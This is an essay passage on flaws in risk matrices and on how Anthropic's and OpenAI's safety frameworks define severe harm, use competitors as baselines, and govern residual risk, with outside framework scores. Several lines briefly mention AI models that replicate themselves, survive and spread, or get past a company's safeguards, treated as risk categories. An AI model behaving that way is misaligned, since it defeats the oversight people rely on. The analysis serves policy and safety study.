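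One example used by Thomas and colleagues is a well that is losing drilling fluid. They took three possible outcomes from the engineers who first published the example and scored them on a six-by-six matrix. The expected losses below use the single value they assigned to each cost range for a later calculation.

| Outcome | Probability | Assumed cost | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
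| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3m | 5 × 4 = 20 | $1.2m |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5m | 3 × 5 = 15 | $1.25m |
| Blowout | 5% | $50m | 2 × 6 = 12 | $2.5m |

The matrix ranks the blowout last, although the blowout has the highest expected loss. The ranking also depends on the direction of the scales. Five of the 30 papers gave the lowest numbers to the worst categories, so a low score meant high priority. If the engineers number the categories this way and multiply as before, the blowout scores 1 × 5 = 5, the fluid losses score 6 and the well-control problem scores 8. The blowout moves from last place to first, although its estimated probability and cost are the same.

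Small changes to the category boundaries had a similar effect. Thomas and colleagues made each category a fixed multiple of the one below and varied this multiple from about 2 to 3.5. In three of the four versions they tried, changing the multiple changed the ranking of the three outcomes.

They also measured distortion with a "lie factor", which divides the percentage difference between two real quantities by the percentage difference between their scores. The blowout costs 300% more than the well-control problem but its severity score is 20% higher, giving a lie factor of 15. One published matrix had an average lie factor of 5,935 on its probability axis. The top cost category in the example matrix begins at $20 million, so a loss of about $50 billion, the scale of BP's Macondo blowout, would get the same severity score as a loss of just over $20 million.

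The people who fill in matrices also introduce errors. In six of the papers with enough data, 83% of the probability scores were in the middle categories, compared with 52% of the consequence scores. This bunching of probability scores compresses the scale further. *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases* (Smith et al., 2009) also found likelihood scores bunched in the middle in industry data, and a systematic increase in consequence scores.

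Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. But their evidence comes from worked examples in papers, which do not show what the companies went on to do. An engineer who saw a blowout ranked below lost drilling fluid might well have overruled the matrix. Thomas and colleagues accept that using a matrix may be better than doing nothing, since any method that makes people discuss the risks will help.

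### How people read matrices

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with members of the British public. The scenarios were about flooding, and the scales came from the UK government's National Risk Register, in which each likelihood category is five times higher than the one before.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. They answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. People with the standard matrix got 7.6 right on average, and people with the text got 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only people with the growing-cell matrix did significantly better than those with the text, and they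 still averaged fewer than eight correct answers.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, tested a change to the labels. Some participants saw categories numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which matched the fivefold steps between categories. The researchers told both groups about the steps. The average score was 7.6 with the ordinary labels and 10.4 with the new ones, an effect size (Cohen's *f*) of 0.41. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could read directly from the new labels. Without these questions, the effect size was still 0.34.

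So people seem to treat a "4" as slightly worse than a "3" even after being told that it is five times worse. Better labels help a lot, though participants who had them still got more than four in ten questions wrong. However, participants in this experiment did better with the standard matrix than with text on a broader score that included easier questions (14.0 versus 12.9 out of 24). They saw only one or two unnamed risks at a time, and most had never used a matrix, so professionals comparing dozens of familiar risks might do better or worse.

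In a leaflet, the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group that ran the experiments, reports preliminary evidence that people favoured measures that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. This is the same mistake as paying for the safeguard that lowers a score from 12 to 9. The centre advises against using colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

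People also interpret verbal categories differently. Thomas and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Budescu and colleagues of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's terms for uncertainty. Participants gave "very likely" values between 43% and 99%, even though they had guidelines defining it as a probability above 90%. Budescu argued that such phrases create an "illusion of communication". Numerical definitions also vary between the oil papers. In one, "frequent" means more than once a year, and in another it means more than once in ten years.

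### The case for keeping them

In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017) accepts Cox's criticisms but thinks most of them apply only when a company uses a matrix alone. Talbot, who helped build a software platform for making matrices, values them for starting discussions, keeping workshops focused and showing busy executives which risks need attention. In Talbot's view, it hardly matters whether a top-ten risk ranks third or fourth. Elsewhere, Talbot points out that Cox recommended caution rather than abolition, and that Cox's own severity table was poorly defined.

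This is a good defence of using a matrix to decide which risks to discuss. It works less well for the catastrophe, which would not reach the top ten of a long register if it scored 5. Talbot would add precise definitions and a separate comparison of costs and benefits. The comparison, rather than the matrix, would correct the error, and the company would need to carry it out for low-scoring risks as well.

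Better design can correct much of the arithmetic. Vatanpour and colleagues mention E. S. Levine's proposal to use logarithmic scales, on which each category is a fixed multiple of the one before. A company could use tenfold steps on both axes, with enough categories to cover every risk it can imagine, and add the two category numbers instead of multiplying them, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For example, a likelihood of 0.1% to 1% could be category 3, and 10% to 100% category 5. A loss of $1 million to $10 million could be category 1, and $10 trillion to $100 trillion category 8. The catastrophe then scores 3 + 8 = 11, and the 40% chance of a $100 million loss scores 5 + 3 = 8.

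If neither scale has an open-ended category, two events whose scores differ by at least two will always be in the right order, because events with the same score can differ in risk by at most a factor of 100. Adding and multiplying scores can rank events differently, although Talbot writes that the two methods give the same functional results. In the five-by-five matrix, a very likely but trivial event (likelihood 5, severity 1) scores lower than a moderate one (likelihood 2, severity 3) if we multiply, but higher if we add.

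Some organisations are improving their matrices along these lines. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a coherent framework for the matrices that weather services use to set warning levels, and a consistent way to evaluate the warnings. In *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation*, the New Zealand Government tells agencies to use approved quantitative methods if they have them, and otherwise to use matrices with clearly defined categories.

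The alternative is to estimate the quantities directly. Krisper, whose research group is developing a quantitative tool, recommends giving a plausible range for each input, running many simulations and plotting the chance that losses exceed each amount. Defenders of matrices object that numbers like these can look more reliable than they are. Vatanpour and colleagues report that Ball and Watt (2013), in reviewing the criticisms, stressed that all risk assessment relies on subjective estimates. Sutherland and colleagues recognise the danger of false precision but think vague language is worse. They cite intelligence analysts who used "serious possibility" for odds ranging from 20/80 to 80/20.

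The catastrophe's expected harm exceeds that of the 40% event at any probability above 0.0004%, so the matrix's ranking would be right only if the estimate of 0.1% were more than 250 times too high. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe precisely, and some people would put it below 0.0004%. If they stated their estimate, others could challenge it, whereas "under 1%" covers both that estimate and 0.1%.

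### Distorted scores and missing losses

The distortions described so far affect the losses that a company enters in a matrix. Whoever writes the severity scale makes a separate choice about whose losses to enter. In guidance on building matrices, Talbot suggests starting with what would count as catastrophic, such as a financial loss that would destroy the organisation, and setting the other categories as percentages of it. A number of deaths could also define the top category, if that many deaths might cause "the end of your organization". The same grid could instead use the severity scale described in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, which counts deaths and weighted injuries directly, for example from one to ten.

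The two faults need different remedies, though critics of risk matrices often combine them. To show this, the table scores the three risks from the earlier example on the five-by-five matrix, first by the company's own loss and then by the harm to society, and gives their expected values for comparison.

| Risk | Matrix score, company's loss | Matrix score, societal harm | Company's expected loss | Expected societal harm |
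|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright suit | 15 | at most 15 | $2bn | at most $2bn |
| Catastrophe | 5 | 5 | $0.5bn | $10bn |
| Scams | 15 | 25 | $0.05bn | $5bn |

If the company switches to a societal severity scale but keeps the matrix, the scams move from joint first to first place alone. The catastrophe stays last, because losing the whole company and losing $10 trillion both fall in the highest severity category. If the company instead abandons the matrix and calculates its own expected losses exactly, it gets the earlier ranking by exposure, with the scams last. Krisper's quantitative method could also produce this result, since its final step compares the losses with the organisation's risk appetite. The company will rank the catastrophe first only if it makes both changes.

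The open-ended top category has much the same effect as limited liability. Even a company that cares about everyone's losses, if it uses this matrix, stops distinguishing between disasters once losses reach $1 billion.

Sutherland and colleagues warn that the "impact" in a matrix can leave out externalities, meaning effects on people outside the decision. Their better labels would not fix this, because if a company's severity scale includes only its own costs, the labels will help its staff understand those costs more accurately but the score will still leave out harm to other people.

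## What the AI companies' frameworks say about whose harm counts

An AI company's definition of severe harm determines whose losses its safety framework counts. Anthropic and OpenAI both define severe harm by its effects on people, economies and institutions. Neither definition mentions lawsuits, lost revenue or reputation, so the wording doesn't support the charge that these companies rank risks by their own potential losses. Their interests could still affect decisions in less obvious ways, for example through clauses about competitors, how they weigh benefits and who approves the remaining risk.

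NVIDIA and Cohere are only two of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR counted, and they may not be typical. Both sell mainly to other businesses, so they may have more reason to score risks as companies do in enterprise risk management (ERM).

### The current texts

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI has two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April 2025, sets out its own approach to the gravest risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. When OpenAI (2026) published the second document on 28 May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

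That foundation is due to change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had decided its framework, written mostly in 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that models were approaching or reaching the framework's "critical" thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The announcement still referred readers to the April 2025 version of the framework, which OpenAI had said it expected to update before any model reached that level.

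| Document | Harm covered | How the company grades risk | Who accepts residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or destabilised global systems; no figures | Four capability thresholds, plus a written assessment of the remaining risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and a separate trust |
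| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | High and Critical capability thresholds in three fields | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group and with oversight by a board committee |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses from a single incident | Three capability tiers in each of three fields; none yet for manipulation | The same internal process, with oversight by the board of OpenAI Ireland for the EU |

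### Harms inside and outside the definitions

In the earlier example, a company faced a copyright suit, a $10 trillion catastrophe and $5 billion of losses from AI-written scams. All three documents cover the catastrophe but none covers the suit. A company that followed them would therefore prepare for the catastrophe however much the suit might cost, which reverses the ranking by organisational exposure.

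The scams fall outside all three definitions. They are ten million separate thefts of $500, for a total of $5 billion, which is far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework. The total exceeds the $1 billion in the Frontier Governance Framework, but that figure applies to a single incident. Anthropic's definition requires a harm to threaten humanity's existence or destabilise global systems, and the scams do neither.

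These documents are meant to cover only the worst risks, so leaving out the scams doesn't mean the companies ignore them. For other concerns, Anthropic refers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms below its framework's severity threshold, which it set high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. But the public can't tell from a safety framework how much money and staff time the scams get compared with the lawsuit. A company may keep an ordinary risk register alongside its safety framework, and the two could compete for the same budget.

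OpenAI's two definitions also describe very different amounts of harm. The older definition's hundreds of billions of dollars is at least 200 times the newer one's $1 billion, and its thousands of deaths is at least 40 times the newer one's 50. A cyberattack that killed 500 people and did little economic damage would meet the newer definition but not the older one. However, the older definition also counts grave injuries. The newer one names only deaths and financial losses, though it gives them as examples of severe harm, not a complete list.

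Anthropic uses the term "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves the statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. The term can therefore cover harms that are hard to count in deaths or dollars, such as a rapid shift in the global balance of power. This is broader than Guide 51's definition of harm, which leaves out institutions, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a given event qualifies. Only one threshold has a clear measure of severity. It covers AI systems that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

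OpenAI's framework includes the company itself as a possible victim. Among the dangers of a model with Critical cyber ability, OpenAI lists attacks on military systems, industrial systems and "OpenAI infrastructure". Under the High threshold, the company's loss counts because it could lead to losses for the public. A model that could get past OpenAI's technical safeguards could stop the company from tracking and reducing all the other risks.

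### Grading by ability

Both companies rely on capability thresholds rather than multiplying a likelihood score by a severity score. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, for example, if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

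The tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework work similarly. For cyber and biological threats, the top two reuse much of the wording of High and Critical. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for most of its risk categories, but the published tiers give no figures for either, so readers still can't compare the risk from a Tier 2 cyber model with the risk from a Tier 2 biological one.

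The highest tier is also open-ended, like the top severity category of a risk matrix. A model that could help an expert create one dangerous new pathogen is in the same tier as a model that could help create a hundred. This matters less than it would in a matrix, because the tier determines what safeguards a model needs rather than how soon its risks are addressed. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Once such safeguards exist, the company still has to judge whether they are enough for the more dangerous of the two models.

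Anthropic's earlier policies attached specific controls to numbered AI Safety Levels. It found these lists too rigid, so for future models it now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must assess the absolute risk left after safeguards for each threat, and then the overall risk. On its web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes these reports as quantifying risk, but the policy doesn't require numbers.

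One of Anthropic's thresholds includes a commercial consideration. A model counts as having automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", which means within a factor of five. A model that could replace them at ten times the cost would not meet this test. Cost may be a fair proxy for how quickly the company would put such a model to work. Anthropic also considers the threshold met, regardless of cost, if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

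OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework draws partly on conventional risk management. OpenAI says international standards inform its approach, and names ISO 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. It also credits METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies. OpenAI doesn't say what it took from each source, so this is evidence of influence but not of an inherited fault.

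OpenAI's document is closest to enterprise risk management in its chapter on information security. It describes a "risk-based approach to allocate resources effectively", which protects critical assets including model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and customer data. Theft of the weights would hurt the company, and could also hurt the public if the thieves removed the safeguards. The company's interests and the public's mostly coincide here, so a company might protect its weights well for purely selfish reasons.

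They can also diverge. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard must withstand. In its policy's changelog, the company justified this by harm to the public, arguing that a biological attack would more likely come from the many users who might get round a model's safeguards than from the few employees able to steal the model. A company worried only about its trade secrets would have had good reason to keep insiders on the list. But protecting against insiders is also expensive and inconvenient, so the change could have served the company as well.

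### Categories that come and go

Before OpenAI applies any threshold, it has to decide which dangers to track. The second version of the Preparedness Framework introduced five criteria, all of which a risk must meet:

- **Plausible.** There is an identifiable way for frontier AI to cause the severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can test for abilities that closely track the potential for harm.
- **Severe.** The harm could reach the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in the definition.
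- **Net new.** Nobody could cause the harm in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly prevent it once it was under way.

Together, the criteria give more weight to sudden disasters than to slow damage. If persuasive chatbots gradually reduced trust in elections over ten years, the harm might be enormous, but it would be hard to measure in a model before release, its link to any one model would be uncertain, and society would have ten years to respond. It could fail two or three of the criteria without being any less harmful in total. ERM has a similar weakness with diffuse harms, but the cause is different because the criteria don't refer to who would bear the losses.

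The same revision removed persuasion from the tracked categories. The first version had set the Critical threshold at content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief they would normally resist, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI says it removed the category because many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI content, and because persuasion risks don't fit the framework's criteria. Fortune (2025) reported that the company said it would handle persuasion risks through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by monitoring for violations after release.

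thezvi accepted that some aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denied that this excused OpenAI from tracking it. The objection is a good one, because the same could be said of pandemics. The framework itself lists better public policy and pandemic preparedness among the responses to Critical biological ability, and OpenAI still tracks biological threats. The second reason is stronger, but OpenAI wrote the criteria in the same revision that removed persuasion, so they justify the removal only if they are good criteria.

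Dropping persuasion could have been convenient for OpenAI, which sells chatbots, since a persuasive chatbot is often a useful one. Other changes in the same revision are harder to explain this way. OpenAI made AI self-improvement its own tracked category, with a Critical threshold that would halt further development until adequate safeguards had been specified, and that rule could be among the most expensive an AI company could adopt.

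OpenAI also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories, although it thinks nuclear risks are probably much more severe than radiological ones. It explains that building a nuclear weapon requires scarce materials and classified knowledge, and that nobody can fully study the risk without classified information. The company moved these weapons to its "research categories", which it continues to investigate. It did the same with models that replicate themselves or undermine their safeguards. Requiring risks to be measurable may be sensible for a system built on tests, but it means the company can stop formally tracking a danger because it can't test for it, however great the harm.

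Persuasion returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which lists it as a systemic risk and includes election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes. OpenAI wrote that document to meet legal requirements, so it seems to have restored because of the law a public harm that it had removed from its voluntary framework. The restoration is only partial, since OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, doesn't describe any tiers, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This may be true for influence operations, which depend on what people do with a model over weeks or months, but monitoring can only find manipulation that has already begun.

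Anthropic has changed its thresholds too. In 2024 it turned its threshold for models that can survive and spread on their own into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. It said the abilities it had first chosen didn't justify the stricter standard. The same update added a threshold for AI research, and another in 2025 added one for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons. In the latest version, Anthropic clarifies that the threshold for automated research is not met if AI tools keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. It says it wants to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement but admits this has been difficult to define. Since Anthropic both defines the threshold and decides whether it has been met, even a well-argued clarification can postpone a burdensome requirement.

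### Using competitors as the baseline

Both companies measure marginal risk against a baseline that includes other companies' models, so a competitor's conduct can affect how much risk they accept.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that five companies each have a model without safeguards that could help terrorists cause the $10 trillion catastrophe, and that the chance of the catastrophe is 1% a year. If all five added safeguards, the chance would fall to zero. If only one did, the terrorists could use the other four models, and the chance would fall to 0.95%. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds only 0.05 percentage points. These five contributions add up to 0.25 points, so the companies' analyses together leave out three-quarters of the risk.

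Marginal analysis is still the right way to work out what one company can achieve alone. A company that can't influence the other four can remove only 0.05 percentage points. This is not negligible, since 0.05% of $10 trillion is $5 billion of expected harm a year.

OpenAI's clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that this happened, it may adjust its own safeguards in that capability area. To do so, it must judge that the change doesn't "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to show that they are.

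Fortune described the company as willing to consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework's text is somewhat stricter, because it allows weaker safeguards but still requires some. But the minimum depends on the least careful competitor, and if that competitor has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective. The framework also doesn't define a meaningful increase, and a company could argue that 0.05 points isn't one.

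If every developer adopted and followed OpenAI's clause, none could use it to relax its safeguards first, because each would have to wait for another to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The clause is a response to developers who don't have such rules, but it could still spread those developers' standards to companies that do.

Other companies' models can also influence OpenAI's decisions when it hasn't invoked the special clause. When the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments". The requirement to announce an adjustment applies only to the special clause. The threshold for biological weapons, by contrast, uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, so a competitor can't make a model look less capable by releasing a similar one.

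Anthropic (2026) announced a larger change on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. The previous text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures kept risks below acceptable levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explains that the original policy also committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

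Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

In the example of the five companies, the old policy would have required Anthropic to control its own model's risk whatever the other four did. The new one allows Anthropic to argue that it should go ahead with the model because the others already pose most of the risk. This could benefit the public if Anthropic's presence makes the other companies safer, and it would certainly benefit Anthropic's business. Any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals could make the same argument.

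Anthropic attached conditions that make the marginal-risk argument harder to misuse. If it believes the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must use its Risk Report to compare its models with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk even if its marginal contribution is small. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, must approve the report.

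The policy also contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
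- If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower effort or cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model.

The first two commitments require delay only when the evidence about competitors is strong. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. Neither commitment would cover a company that is slightly ahead and has one careful rival and one careless one. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

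The company's costs appear most clearly in the third commitment. Suppose a competitor spends $100 million on a safeguard that reduces expected harm by $5 billion, and Anthropic would have to spend $300 million on the same safeguard. Society would gain from either purchase, but the commitment wouldn't apply to Anthropic because its cost would be higher than the competitor's. Anthropic might buy the safeguard anyway, since the commitment is a minimum.

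### Benefits to the world and benefits to the company

In enterprise risk management (ERM), a company judges a risk by how it could affect the company's own objectives. Anthropic instead aims to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large", and each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. As written, this is close to comparing societal harm with societal benefit.

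The company's own success can still count as a benefit. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, its analysis of benefits may include its mission and its "ability to contribute to AI safety research and policy development". That ability depends on revenue, staff and influence, which all tend to grow with the business. Suppose a new model would bring its users $8 billion of benefits and cause $10 billion of expected harm. It would fail the comparison, but it would pass if the company added $3 billion for the safety research that its sales would make possible. The $3 billion estimate could be accurate, but outsiders would find it hard to check, and the people making it would be the ones who wanted to release the model.

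Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic acknowledges that necessary safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This is partly why it publishes a roadmap of safety goals. Publishing the goals is meant to make the work harder to neglect, though Anthropic describes them as goals it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't have a comparable test of benefits against risks. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which sounds more absolute but leaves the meaning of "sufficiently" open. The Safety Advisory Group also tries to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. A safeguard that is less disruptive to users may also be less disruptive to sales, so the group can let commercial convenience influence which adequate safeguard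 it chooses, though it can't choose an inadequate one.

### Approving the risk that remains

The frameworks look most like ERM in their procedures for accepting residual risk. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next, then inform the board and the trust. Management decides and the board oversees, much as COSO and ISO 31000 recommend, but most of the people who would bear the harm are outside the company.

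None of the three documents sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. OpenAI refers to "acceptable levels" and adds safety margins, for example by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when tests can't rule that out. This is a cautious way to handle uncertainty about a model's abilities, but the public can't learn from it what chance of 50 deaths, or of a million, the company would accept.

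Outsiders have a limited role. OpenAI may ask independent experts for opinions and will work with outside testers when it thinks a deployment warrants it. Anthropic must obtain an external review if its Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The trust approves the reviewers and can request a review at other times. Reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't stop a model. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

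Anthropic thinks companies shouldn't have the final say indefinitely. It writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. Abrahamsen and Aven similarly conclude that if anyone sets the criteria, it should be the authorities.

### Legal requirements

The EU's Code of Practice defines systemic risk by its effects on the public, which prevents signatories from measuring risk by their own losses. But it allows them to express their estimates as a risk matrix, so they could still rank harms to the public incorrectly.

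OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code requires. The company still writes the document, runs the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its legal department oversees updates and decides which are necessary, although safety staff can propose them and board committees review the important ones.

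The California law gives companies a financial reason to keep their promises. But the maximum fine is $1 million, so the fine alone would not persuade a company to buy the $1 billion safeguard in the earlier example. An investigation or bad publicity might cost the company much more than the fine.

Penalising a company for breaking its own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI now separate their legal compliance documents from their voluntary policies. Anthropic says this keeps its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires and use different definitions. Both purposes are reasonable, but the separation may also mean that a company can be fined for breaking the promises in its compliance document and not for breaking the more demanding ones in its voluntary policy.

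## What outside assessments of the frameworks found

A company can define severe harm by its effects on the public and still commit to very little. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, examined what twelve companies commit to in their frameworks. They drew up 65 criteria from practice in other high-risk industries and scored each framework on each one, from 0% if it didn't mention the practice to 100% if it met the highest possible standard. They then weighted the scores by how important they judged each criterion to be.

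| Company | Governance | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 18% |
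| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 18% |
| Best practice of all twelve | 75% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary framework that matches the best score any company achieved on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

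### The lowest scores

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for looking for unknown risks before release, and the other three scored at most 10%. The criterion is open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for any kind of danger instead of checking for those already on a list. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI planned something similar, with a team to find and add new categories of risk, and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. Meta did better on finding new risks after release, because it holds workshops with experts and is willing to add "entirely new risk domains".

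All twelve frameworks scored below 25% for defining their risk tolerance. None stated a tolerance that combined a severity with a probability. For example, xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain attacks, but doesn't specify what probability of such an event the company would accept.

Meta had the highest score for tolerance, 22%, because it lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. The $5 billion of AI-written scams in the earlier example fell outside the definitions used by Anthropic and OpenAI, but could fall within Meta's. But Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" the harm, and the company could argue that scammers have other tools.

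Governance scores were also low. If the frameworks descended from enterprise risk management (ERM) and companies had copied its procedures, the frameworks should include a senior risk officer, a central risk team and internal audit. The median score for a senior risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described one in detail. The median for a central risk team was also 0%, and the highest score was NVIDIA's 50%. Seven companies scored 0% for internal audit.

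Microsoft and Amazon are large companies with established corporate governance, so they should have had the most ERM practice to carry into their frameworks. Yet they scored only 25% and 21% for governance, well behind Anthropic. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from which SaferAI took its criteria, observes that the early frameworks generally didn't cite or build on the risk management literature. Together, these findings are good evidence that developers didn't simply copy ERM's procedures. But a manager can rank risks by the company's losses without having read COSO, so the lack of those procedures doesn't rule out that developers ranked risks this way.

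Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gaps have different causes. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and auditors for decades, so AI companies could adopt them now. This would explain why combining the best governance practices gives a score of 75%, while the median is 20%. For risk analysis, combining the best practices gives only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet invented good methods for frontier AI.

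### How much the scores can tell us

The scores are based on what companies have published, so a company that made detailed promises and ignored them would score higher than one with excellent private safeguards and a short framework. Companies also get credit for having a practice, even if it is poor. For example, a company can score well for defining a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

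SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether the scores are too generous.

A company's rank depends on what the assessor counts. SaferAI put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). AI Lab Watch, which also considers factors such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

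Because firm promises scored higher than vague ones, SaferAI could track how two companies' frameworks changed during the study. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The final version also left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber ability.

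The third version of Google DeepMind's framework is also less specific than the second. The second version set a threshold at AI research progressing substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. The third compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no figure. It no longer names the three internal councils that reviewed decisions. Both companies may have had good reasons for these changes, but neither published a clear justification.

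A company can give up what may be its most important promise and keep nearly the same SaferAI score. SaferAI finished scoring version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy before Anthropic released version 3, with a long explanation of its changes, in February 2026. Version 2.2 still contained the commitment to pause, and Anthropic scored 50% on the relevant criterion. That criterion carries only 3.25% of the total weight, so losing all credit for it would lower Anthropic's overall score by about 1.6 percentage points, just enough to put it behind OpenAI if nothing else changed.

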